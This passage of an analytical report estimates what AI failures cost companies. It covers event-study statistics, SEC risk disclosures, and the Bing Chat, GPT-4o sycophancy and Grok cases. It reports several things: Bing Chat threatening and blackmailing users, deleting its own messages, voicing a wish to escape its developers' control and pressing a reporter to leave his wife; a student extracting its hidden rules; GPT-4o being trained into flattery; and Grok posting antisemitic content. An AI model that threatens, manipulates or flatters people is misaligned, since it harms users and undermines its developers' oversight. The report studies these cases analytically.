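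The usual test divides the average return by s ÷ √n, where s is the normal variation of the returns and n is the number of firms. This is correct only if the returns are independent and no more variable than usual, and neither is likely after a cyberattack.

Clustering breaks the assumption of independence. Similar companies respond to the same news, so some of their noise is shared and doesn't cancel out in the average. If r is the average correlation between the firms' abnormal returns, then:

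standard error = (s ÷ √n) × √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Celeny and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.012, but its effect adds up over the 1,128 pairs among the 48 firms in their more restricted sample. It multiplies the simple standard error by √(1 + 47 × 0.012), or 1.25, so the true standard error is about 25% larger.

The other problem is event-induced variance. Researchers usually estimate s from ordinary days, but an attack may ruin one company and barely affect another, so returns differ more across companies than usual. The correction scales each return by the share's normal volatility, then replaces the ordinary variation with the spread of these scaled returns across companies around the events.

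In a made-up example, 100 attacks have an average return of −0.5%. If shares normally vary by 2%, the standard error is 0.2% and the test statistic is −2.5, which looks convincing. But if returns vary by 4% around the attacks, the standard error doubles to 0.4% and the statistic shrinks to −1.25. If clustering raises the standard error by another 25%, the statistic becomes −1.0, which chance alone could easily produce.

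The real data showed a very similar pattern. For 126 incidents at the 48 firms, the test statistic was −2.58 before any correction, −2.10 after the correction for clustering, and −1.23 after both corrections. Celeny and colleagues tried six combinations of sample and method, and none gave a significant result after both corrections. The uncorrected statistics in their table correspond to p-values between about 1% and 6%, which is weaker evidence than the significance "well below the 1% level" that they describe.

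The corrections barely change the estimated average loss, which is still about 0.8%, but they make it less certain. The corrected figures are compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 2% to a small gain, so they don't show that cyberattacks cost companies nothing either.

Celeny and colleagues single out data breaches as an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. That result is significant at the 5% level in one version of the analysis but only at the 10% level in another. Because they tested ten types of incident, about one would be expected to pass the 10% threshold by chance alone. Their finding that health companies suffer most, with an average loss of 5.2%, is even weaker, because it was not significant and its sign reversed with a different estimation method.

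*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the research by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, adds another reason for the corrections. It cites evidence that attacks also affect trading in rivals' shares and the cyber insurance industry, so the companies in the sample may not be independent cases.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) reached a less sceptical conclusion from 776 attacks on American companies over the same years. It estimates an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were larger when influential outlets covered the attack and when the company had not been attacked before. They were also larger at companies with stronger data-privacy systems, perhaps because investors had trusted those systems more. If the same is true of AI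 failures, a cautious developer could lose more from one than a careless developer would.

Clustering is probably worse in studies of AI failures, because many of the failures involve a few technology companies whose shares all respond to news about AI. With 120 firms and an average correlation of 0.05 between their returns, the standard error would be 2.6 times the one that assumes independent returns, and a test statistic of −3 would shrink to about −1.1.

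### What companies warn investors about

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be held liable for misleading investors. Their filings are therefore some evidence of which AI failures they expect to be expensive.

The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Damage to reputation is the most common worry, according to National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025), which draws on research by The Conference Board, a business research group. It appears in the filings of 38% of the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that one in five mention AI-related threats to cybersecurity and 41 companies list changing regulation.

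The most common reputational warning, from 45 companies, was that an AI project might fail to deliver what the company had promised. Another 42 cited AI that deals directly with customers, which is closer to the failures of Bard and Gemini, and 24 mentioned privacy. Most of the warnings are not specifically about misbehaving chatbots.

These counts are a poor guide to expected losses. According to the National Law Review, lawyers draft such warnings defensively and often look at what other companies have written. The totals also differ between counts. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* describes a separate count by the Autonomy Institute, a think tank, in which two in five companies disclosed cyber threats from AI, twice The Conference Board's share, and at least 100 mentioned bias.

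### Matching incidents to filings

A better test is whether companies warn about the failures they actually have. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies and used AI models to classify both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, false information and security weaknesses. In checks on samples of 100, a human coder agreed closely with the main model. For 1,901 incidents they had filings from both before and after the event, which gave four possible outcomes:

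| | Company had already disclosed the risk type | Company had not disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed at the next filing | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed at the next filing | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before the event or in its next filing. That proportion has fallen from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies widened their warnings after the release of ChatGPT.

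"Covered" is a generous label. In November 2024 Gemini told a student to die, which was plainly an alignment failure. The incident counts as covered because Alphabet's filings before and after it warned of that type of risk. The filings did not have to mention the student or describe a similar conversation. Almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

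Afterwards, companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of the covered incidents and changed it only in general terms in another 44%. Only 23 incidents, or 1% of all those matched, led to a revision that mentioned the specific technology, product or harm.

Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable performance and security weaknesses, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. To test whether companies that list many risks could produce this gap by chance, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. By chance, companies would have disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance, but they actually disclosed 1%.

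They conclude that filings record risks to the company and leave out much of the harm to everyone else. People who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can complain, sue or leave, which makes their harm a risk to the company. Disinformation harms the public, and usually nobody in particular has a claim. The wording of the warnings supports this reading, since the passages for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the category of AI safety, failures and limitations named only the company as the victim.

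The data cannot prove the explanation, because the researchers observed disclosures and not costs. A missed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have reported the cost. Company size also makes the data harder to interpret, because a loss that would alarm investors in a small company may be immaterial at Amazon. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of its 72, even though some of these incidents harmed the companies themselves.

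In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents to 21 listed American companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident for mentions of it. Only four incidents, or 1.3%, appeared with enough detail to identify them, and three more appeared only through a lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278, the filings contained nothing beyond general language about a similar technology or harm. The search seems to have been thorough, since the researchers also read the full filings for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures they had missed.

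The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have formal legal consequences or a visible effect on the accounts. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving car business. These are some of the clearest dollar figures for any AI incident, but neither company develops frontier models.

### Whether a warning softens the fall

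According to Allmendinger and colleagues, a 2026 article by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang in the magazine *Global Focus* found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. If the warning itself causes the smaller fall, a company could protect its share price just by publishing a short legal disclosure.

But the warning may only bring the loss forward. Suppose investors learn that a company has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost $1 billion. They take $100 million off its value straight away, and if the failure happens the shares lose only the remaining $900 million. An event study would record a smaller reaction, although the total loss is the same.

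Company size could also explain the pattern, even if the warnings had no effect. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of their incidents, against 17% for the other 137. Those eight include very large firms such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and Song and colleagues found that large firms' shares fall less. A fair test would compare companies of similar size.

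Investors might also demand a higher return for bearing AI risk all the time, not only when something goes wrong. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether shares that are more exposed to news about a given AI risk earn different returns. Misinformation was the only area with consistent evidence of an effect. In principle, event studies miss this cost, because investors who demand a higher return pay less for the shares all year round. But the paper links heavy coverage of misinformation to policy attention and clearer regulation, so the premium probably reflects uncertainty over AI policy more than the financial cost of chatbots' false statements.

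### Damage to reputation

In the RealHarm collection of chatbot failures, damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues judged the damage severe in about a fifth of these, or roughly 18% of all incidents. The severe cases include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that denied the Holocaust in 2016, and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results.

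The 90% figure is less informative than it sounds, because nearly every failure that becomes public has already embarrassed someone. An incident counted as severe if, for example, major international media covered it or the company had to withdraw or urgently change the system. Neither shows that customers left. But the damage does seem as skewed as the dollar losses from cyberattacks, so a developer that budgeted for the typical incident would set aside far too little.

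Severity also varied with the cause. More than a third of all incidents involved false or invented information. Users manipulated the chatbot into breaking its rules in only about 10% of incidents, but these did medium or severe damage more often than incidents in which the chatbot lost track of the conversation. Some of the worst incidents are therefore closer to misuse than to alignment failure.

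### How many of the incidents are alignment failures

The samples differ greatly in how much they can reveal about the developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

| Study | Sample | Alignment failures by frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 120 AI service failures at listed companies | Probably few, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private |
| Durongkadej and colleagues | Five US financial firms | None |
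| Chinchankar | Three stories about Amazon, Apple and Google | None involving a frontier model |
| Celeny and colleagues | 167 cyberattacks | None |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 incidents matched to filings | Some, mainly at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, among many errors and car accidents |
| Chincholikar and Chawla | 307 incidents at 21 listed companies | Some, at the same three companies |
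| Le Jeune and colleagues | 68 chatbot conversations | Some, among errors and abuse by users |

The three studies with the most relevant incidents don't measure share returns, and none of the share-price studies isolates alignment failures. Researchers could in principle measure share returns around alignment failures alone, but they would need about 36 independent incidents to detect an average loss of 0.5% in shares that normally vary by 1.5% a day. If returns varied twice as much as usual around the failures, they would need 144.

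Chincholikar and Chawla matched 202 incidents to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. They rated 70% of their whole sample as limited in severity, and few such incidents could noticeably move the shares of a company worth trillions of dollars. Including them would pull the average share-price effect towards zero. But if researchers kept only the failures that most investors had heard of, they would have too few listed companies left to average.

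## Bing Chat and GPT-4o: products restricted or withdrawn after a failure

When a developer restricts, withdraws or rolls back a misbehaving product, the use and revenue it loses depend on whether customers hardly notice the change or try a competitor in the meantime and stay there. Google blocked Gemini from generating images of people for six months, while OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an earlier one in about a day.

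A loss too small to move the share price of a company worth trillions of dollars might still show up in the product's user numbers. But as with share prices, it is hard to know what would have happened without the failure, especially when the product has only just launched, as Bing's chatbot had when it began sending people threats.

### Threats and declarations of love

Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI technology. At first only a limited group of testers could use it, including journalists and researchers, who soon published some alarming conversations.

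Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got Bing Chat to reveal its internal code name, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules. Five days later he asked what it knew about him, and it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). It told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted its messages. It also repeatedly insulted Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

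In the most famous conversation, Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. He described it in a New York Times column, which The Irish Times republished as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023). Roose asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and it replied that such a self would be tired of the Bing team's control and want to be alive. After about an hour, it declared that it loved Roose. It then tried to persuade him to leave his wife, and returned to the subject after helping him choose a garden rake.

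Some of Bing Chat's replies were alignment failures by the developer-intention standard, because Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, posted on 15 February, acknowledged that they were not "in line with our designed tone". Roose admits to having pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, so his conversation could be seen as misuse. But he also spent much of the second hour trying to change the subject, and the chatbot threatened von Hagen in reply to a simple question.

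The post offered two explanations. Conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, and said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

Bing Chat's failures could have been discovered before the launch. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to a thread on Microsoft's own forum from 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained that a new Bing chat mode was rude and argumentative, much as testers would describe it in February. The failure had therefore already happened in public eleven weeks before the launch, but it had done Microsoft no harm because hardly anyone noticed. The thread does not prove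 that anyone responsible for the launch had read it.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers. That may well be true, but a rare failure can still become widely known if one of the few people who encounter it writes for the New York Times. Giving journalists early access made any failure more likely to become public, although the limited release also reduced the number of people it could affect.

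### The cap on conversations

On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, with a turn being one question and one reply. In the announcement, a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The 1% figure understates the cap's effect. If replies count as messages, 50 messages is 25 turns, five times the new limit. The post gave no figure for conversations of six to 24 turns, which the cap also cut short. Microsoft also restricted the subject matter. Bing began to end conversations that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*.

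Many testers were angrier about the new limits than about the failure. Futurism quoted Jacob Aron, the news editor of New Scientist, as saying that Microsoft had restricted the chatbot "to the point of being useless". Within five days Microsoft acknowledged that many users wanted longer conversations back and raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to its post *The new Bing and Edge*. The limits rose to 20 and 200 in mid-March, then to 30 and 300 on 1 June, as Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports. By then the limit was longer than about 99% of the conversations users had been having in February, so the cap was a serious restriction for about a month and at least a mild one for three and a half months.

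The engineering work caused by the failure is harder to estimate. Microsoft added a counter that showed users how many turns they had left, and a setting for the chatbot's tone. The counter was clearly a result of the cap on turns. But Microsoft had already been considering a setting for precision and creativity to improve search answers, so only part of the work can be attributed to the failure.

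### What happened to Bing

Use of Bing grew in the weeks after the scandal. Visits rose 15.8% between 7 February and 20 March, while visits to Google fell by nearly 1%, according to the analytics firm Similarweb (Sriram and Mehta, *OpenAI tech gives Microsoft's Bing a boost in search battle with Google*). Bing passed 100 million daily users in early March, and a third of the people testing the chatbot were new to Bing (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft's Bing reaches 100 million daily active users*, 2023). On 4 May Microsoft opened the chatbot to anyone with a Microsoft account and said people had held more than half a billion chats in 90 days.

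These figures show that visits to Bing didn't collapse, but the scandal may still have reduced them. The launch, the scandal and the cap all came within eleven days, so there is no normal period of chatbot use to compare with. Without the scandal, visits might have risen by 20%, or by only 12% if some people visited because of the publicity.

The chatbot was also a small part of Bing. Half a billion chats in 90 days is about 5.6 million a day. Even if each came from a different person, fewer than 6% of Bing's 100 million daily users were chatting on an average day. If the cap had driven a tenth of those people away from Bing altogether, daily users would have fallen by roughly 0.6%, too little to detect against growth of nearly 16%.

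Bing's share of the search market changed little over the longer term. Search Engine Land's *One year later* (2024) cites figures from the analytics firm StatCounter that show it rising from 2.81% to 3.43% worldwide between February 2023 and January 2024, and from 6.35% to 7.87% in the United States. Windows Central's *Despite its big OpenAI push, Microsoft's Bing search market share decreases year-over-year* also used StatCounter data but found a fall, presumably because it compared different months. Microsoft had hoped for a larger gain from what its chief executive called "a new day for search".

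There is little sign that the hostile chatbot spoiled Bing's chance against Google. Before the launch, people were already spending less time on Bing, 33% less in January 2023 than a year earlier, according to Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft's Bing* (2024), and the chatbot helped to reverse that decline. Google's long dominance is a simpler explanation for Bing's disappointing result than a two-week scandal. Microsoft once estimated that an extra percentage point of the search market could bring in $2 billion of revenue, so Bing's worldwide gain of 0.62 points would be worth about $1.2 billion. The failure may have reduced that gain, but the data don't show by how much.

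### Microsoft's share price

The share price is no more informative. University of Maryland's *2023 YTD Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks (Saturday, February 18)* (2023) puts Microsoft's return for the year so far at 7.6% and the Nasdaq's at 12.6%. A week later the University of Maryland had them at 3.9% and 8.9%. The returns for the week after the cap were therefore:

Microsoft: 1.039 ÷ 1.076 − 1 = −3.4%

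Nasdaq: 1.089 ÷ 1.126 − 1 = −3.3%

The gap is about 0.15 percentage points, or $3 billion for a company then worth $1.93 trillion. Against the S&P 500, which fell 2.6%, the gap is 0.8 points, or about $15 billion. If Microsoft's shares normally varied by 1.5% a day, they would normally vary by 3% over that week's four trading days, so both gaps are too small to distinguish from normal variation.

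Most of the bad publicity came in the days before the cap, when investors may already have reacted. Microsoft's market value passed $2 trillion on 8 February, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejoins Apple in $2 Trillion Club as Rally Accelerates* (2023), so it had fallen by at least 3.5% by 17 February. But the shares had risen 29% from their November low, helped by enthusiasm for AI, and some fall after such a rise would have been normal. By 28 April they stood at $303.06, according to StatMuse, well above the $276.76 they touched on 8 February.

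As with Alphabet, only a very large loss in market value would have been detectable. For Microsoft, the threshold was about 3% in a day, or $58 billion. If investors valued search revenue at ten times its annual amount, permanently losing one percentage point of the search market would have reduced Microsoft's value by $20 billion. Bing could therefore have lost a third of its worldwide users without clearly affecting the share price.

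### Why Microsoft kept Bing and dropped Tay

Microsoft had handled an earlier scandal differently. In March 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and took it offline within a day after users goaded it into posting racist messages. Tay never returned as a regular product. The severe failures that Le Jeune and colleagues collected also often ended in a shutdown.

Tay's posts were vile, but not obviously worse than Bing's threats of blackmail. The bigger difference was that Microsoft had more to lose by withdrawing Bing's chatbot, which was central to its challenge to Google, than by withdrawing Tay, an experiment that earned no money. DPD and the Chevrolet dealership, whose chatbots were also among the severe cases, could easily manage without one.

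A shutdown is therefore a poor measure of how much a failure harmed the developer, because developers find it easiest to withdraw the products that matter least to them and keep repairing the ones they depend on. The chatbot Microsoft kept may well have harmed the company more than the one it withdrew.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. Sycophancy in an AI model means telling people what they want to hear or, in words quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

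GPT-4o's sycophancy was an unusually clear alignment failure because OpenAI had already published the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. With Gemini's images, the evidence of what the company intended comes from what it said after the failure.

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, explained the mechanism in more detail. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which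 had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights can reverse the result. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

In this example, the developer decides to give users' feedback more weight, and training then produces a sycophantic model that nobody wanted.

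OpenAI's checks before the launch failed for a similar reason. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, and the group seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' approval and released it, which the company later wrote "was the wrong call".

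OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, so OpenAI probably lost very little usage. The company also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, which will presumably delay some future models.

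ChatGPT's user numbers show no damage. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback and about 700 million by August 2025. However, growth of 200 million could hide a small loss, such as the five million people who would have left if the episode had driven away 1% of users.

### When customers want the model back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Although GPT-4o had a reputation for excessive agreeableness, many users protested its removal. Some missed its warmth, and others had built their work around it. OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to it again.

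The users who wanted GPT-4o back were not necessarily demanding sycophancy. OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic version in April, so the model they wanted back was milder. Some may have objected mainly to losing a familiar product without warning. The protesters were also self-selected, since users happy with GPT-5 had no reason to campaign. Still, many people will find a model warm if it agrees with them and encourages them, and users probably can't easily distinguish that warmth from flattery.

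The April test is better evidence because its users were not campaigning. They tried a version that OpenAI later judged unacceptable and seemed to like it. OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". An alignment failure can therefore make a product more attractive, at least in the short run.

Few of Bing's testers enjoyed being threatened, but many liked the long, strange conversations in which the threats occurred. Microsoft noted in its first-week post that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a market it said it had not fully foreseen. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the most common complaint about chatbots was that they had become too boring.

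This suggests that the market penalises failures that customers dislike, rather than alignment failures in general. If a fault drives away 2% of a product's users but makes the rest use it 5% more, total use rises by about 2.9% (0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029), and the developer gains from a behaviour it never intended. The "loss if visible" in the expected-cost formula would then be negative. Such a fault is also less likely to become visible, since satisfied users seldom complain.

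Flattery may keep users only for a while, since they may come to distrust a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant. OpenAI seemed to think so when it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its account also suggests that the April version lost its appeal quickly, since by Sunday, after two days of watching users' reactions, the company had concluded that something was wrong. But that version was crude enough for people to notice and mock. A subtler one might please users for years, and a developer that looked only at usage would have no reason to change it.

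Some of the harm from a sycophantic model falls on the users who like it, for example when it encourages a delusion or a reckless decision. Customer choice does little to prevent this, so pressure on developers has to come from elsewhere, such as lawsuits over harm to chatbot users or the developers' own rules. OpenAI adopted one such rule when it promised to block launches even when A/B tests look good. To keep that promise, it will sometimes have to hold back a version that users prefer, while a competitor without such a rule can release one.

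## Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025, and the contracts and funding that followed

Elon Musk marketed Grok, xAI's chatbot, as "unfiltered", so some users had chosen it because it said things other chatbots would not. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X, the social network that xAI owns, and even xAI would not defend the posts. At the time xAI was trying to sell Grok to the US government and needed investors to cover its losses, so it risked losing contracts and funding as well as users. The government still bought Grok, though one agency signed with xAI about seven weeks after it signed with OpenAI, and investors later valued xAI more highly than before the posts.

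### What Grok posted and why

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", after a robot Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. It also wrote "Heil Hitler" and claimed that Jews control Hollywood, according to Technology Magazine's *Revealed*. Grok had also embarrassed xAI in May, when, according to PolitiFact, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted.

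Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the chatbot accidentally restored discarded instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the results the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m.

xAI's engineers varied Grok's instructions, compared the results, and blamed three lines: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. Grok therefore tended to match the earlier posts in a thread, even when they were hateful. Microsoft had blamed similar behavior for some of Bing Chat's outbursts.

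Musk explained the failure differently. On 9 July he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which shifts part of the blame to users. Three days later he complained in a post of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). This contradicted xAI's statement that weekend that the fault was independent of the underlying model.

The disagreement between xAI and Musk matters to anyone buying the model. An agency that used it with different instructions would avoid the fault if xAI was right that it was confined to one bot on X, but would inherit it if Musk was right.

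On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced that xAI was deleting the "inappropriate posts" and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. It also removed the old code, rebuilt the system around Grok and began publishing Grok's instructions. Grok was replying on X again within days, so xAI lost very little use of the product.

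### The Pentagon's contract

On 14 July, six days after the posts, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for defence work. Each contract is worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025), so xAI could receive much less. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the contracts as two-year deals.

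xAI got the same ceiling as its three rivals, so the Pentagon does not seem to have marked it down for the posts. But the award is weaker evidence of indifference than the dates suggest. Contracts like these usually take months to prepare, and officials had probably chosen xAI before 8 July. In that case the announcement shows only that they did not cancel.

xAI may have been a late addition, however. A former Pentagon contracting official said that its contract "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had been considering other companies for months. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the remark when she wrote to the defence secretary on 10 September, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025).

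Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether it had gone through a review by DOGE, the cost-cutting office he had led. She also asked what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon planned to use Grok, and who would be accountable for any failures. Her letter gave the Pentagon two weeks to reply. The antisemitic posts were part of her case, but the first two questions were about favouritism, and none of her five questions was about whether the Pentagon had tested Grok for antisemitic output.

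Losing the contract would not have hurt xAI much financially. Its business, including X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The contract's full $200 million would have covered about 11 days of those losses.

### The deal that came late

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, is the only large buyer that appears to have reacted. GSA staff met with xAI staff on 4 June. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes an xAI customer agreement marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", posted by a company that resells software to the government. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports xAI's announcement on 14 July that every federal agency could now buy its products through GSA's main purchasing list.

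In August, GSA announced discounted deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none with xAI. It also left Grok out of a new platform where agencies could try AI models. The reseller's website no longer listed xAI's federal contract.

WIRED reported that GSA had planned a similar deal with xAI and dropped it because of the posts. It attributed the reason to two unnamed people, who said they believed the posts were why. GSA never confirmed this, and told FedScoop that a missing model "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". According to one of WIRED's sources, an employee quoted by Technology Magazine, GSA's managers were still asking for news of Grok a week after the posts, and staff replied, "Do you not read a newspaper?" If that account is accurate, the resistance came from staff rather than managers.

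Politics could also explain the dropped deal. Musk had fallen out with President Trump in June, and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. But the approval was dated 26 June, after the quarrel began, so the quarrel had not stopped the talks by then. Some evidence from inside GSA also suggests that the posts mattered. An official later told FedScoop that the agency's safety team had tried to reproduce the reported problems in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and find their cause (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, 2025). This shows that GSA looked into the posts before signing the second deal, though it doesn't prove that they ended the first.

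At the end of August, WIRED published a leaked email from Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of federal purchasing. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes the email, in which Gruenbaum told his team that xAI "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (the White House). The word "back" supports the claim that GSA had removed xAI, but the email gives no reason for the removal.

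On 25 September, GSA signed an agreement with xAI that let any federal agency use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast until March 2027 for 42 cents, with help from xAI's engineers (GSA, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1 a year. The lower price is weak evidence that xAI had to offer a discount to regain federal business, because Google, Microsoft and Meta had also agreed to charge less than a dollar.

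xAI's loss was therefore a delay of about seven weeks, counted from OpenAI's deal in early August. As heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* pointed out, little money was at stake at these prices. A thousand agencies would together pay $420 for all 18 months. Before the deal, an agency buying 600 licences would have paid $15,402, at the price of $25.67 per person given in Washington Examiner's *GSA announces deal with Musk's xAI for heavily discounted access*.

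xAI presumably gave Grok away to win paying customers later, since the agreement includes a route to more expensive subscriptions. Suppose this government business would eventually bring in $100 million a year, and the delay pushed all of it back by seven weeks. xAI would lose about $13 million of revenue, less than a day's losses in 2025. It would lose more if agencies got used to ChatGPT during those weeks and never switched.

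Opponents could not stop or reverse the deal. More than 30 advocacy groups had asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government. Public Citizen (2025) wrote again in October, arguing that Trump's science adviser had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the president's order against "woke AI". GSA still listed Grok at 42 cents in 2026.

### Advertisers and other customers

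Poland's government called on the European Commission to investigate whether Grok had broken the EU's law on online platforms. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her resignation the day after the posts, but her departure had reportedly been months in the making, so counting it as a cost of the failure would be a mistake.

Advertisers had an obvious reason to leave, because Grok was posting on the same network as their advertisements. If many left, others replaced them, since xAI's advertising revenue rose by $116 million in 2025. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) puts xAI's total revenue for July to September at $813 million, slightly above the year's quarterly average of about $800 million.

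The advertisers most worried about hateful posts may have left before July 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, X and xAI together took in $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone did in the quarter before Musk bought it, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, still regards advertisers as a risk. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock market listing, SpaceX warns that Grok's deliberately irreverent modes, such as "Unhinged" Voice Mode, could provoke "user or advertiser backlash". The posts of July 2025 did not come from one of those modes, but from the ordinary bot that answers people on X. (The filing also describes investigations into sexualised images made with Grok, a separate failure.)

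There is less evidence about business customers. xAI's revenue apart from X reportedly almost doubled to $107 million in the quarter of the posts, and Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that it reached an annual rate of roughly $500 million by the end of the year. Neither figure shows how many companies considered Grok but chose another model because of the posts.

### What investors paid

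xAI's valuation rose at every step for which a figure is available.

| Date | Occasion | Valuation of xAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Funding round | $24 billion |
| March 2025 | Purchase of X | $80 billion, plus $33 billion for X |
| January 2026 | Funding round | $230 billion, including X |
| February 2026 | Sale to SpaceX | $250 billion, including X |

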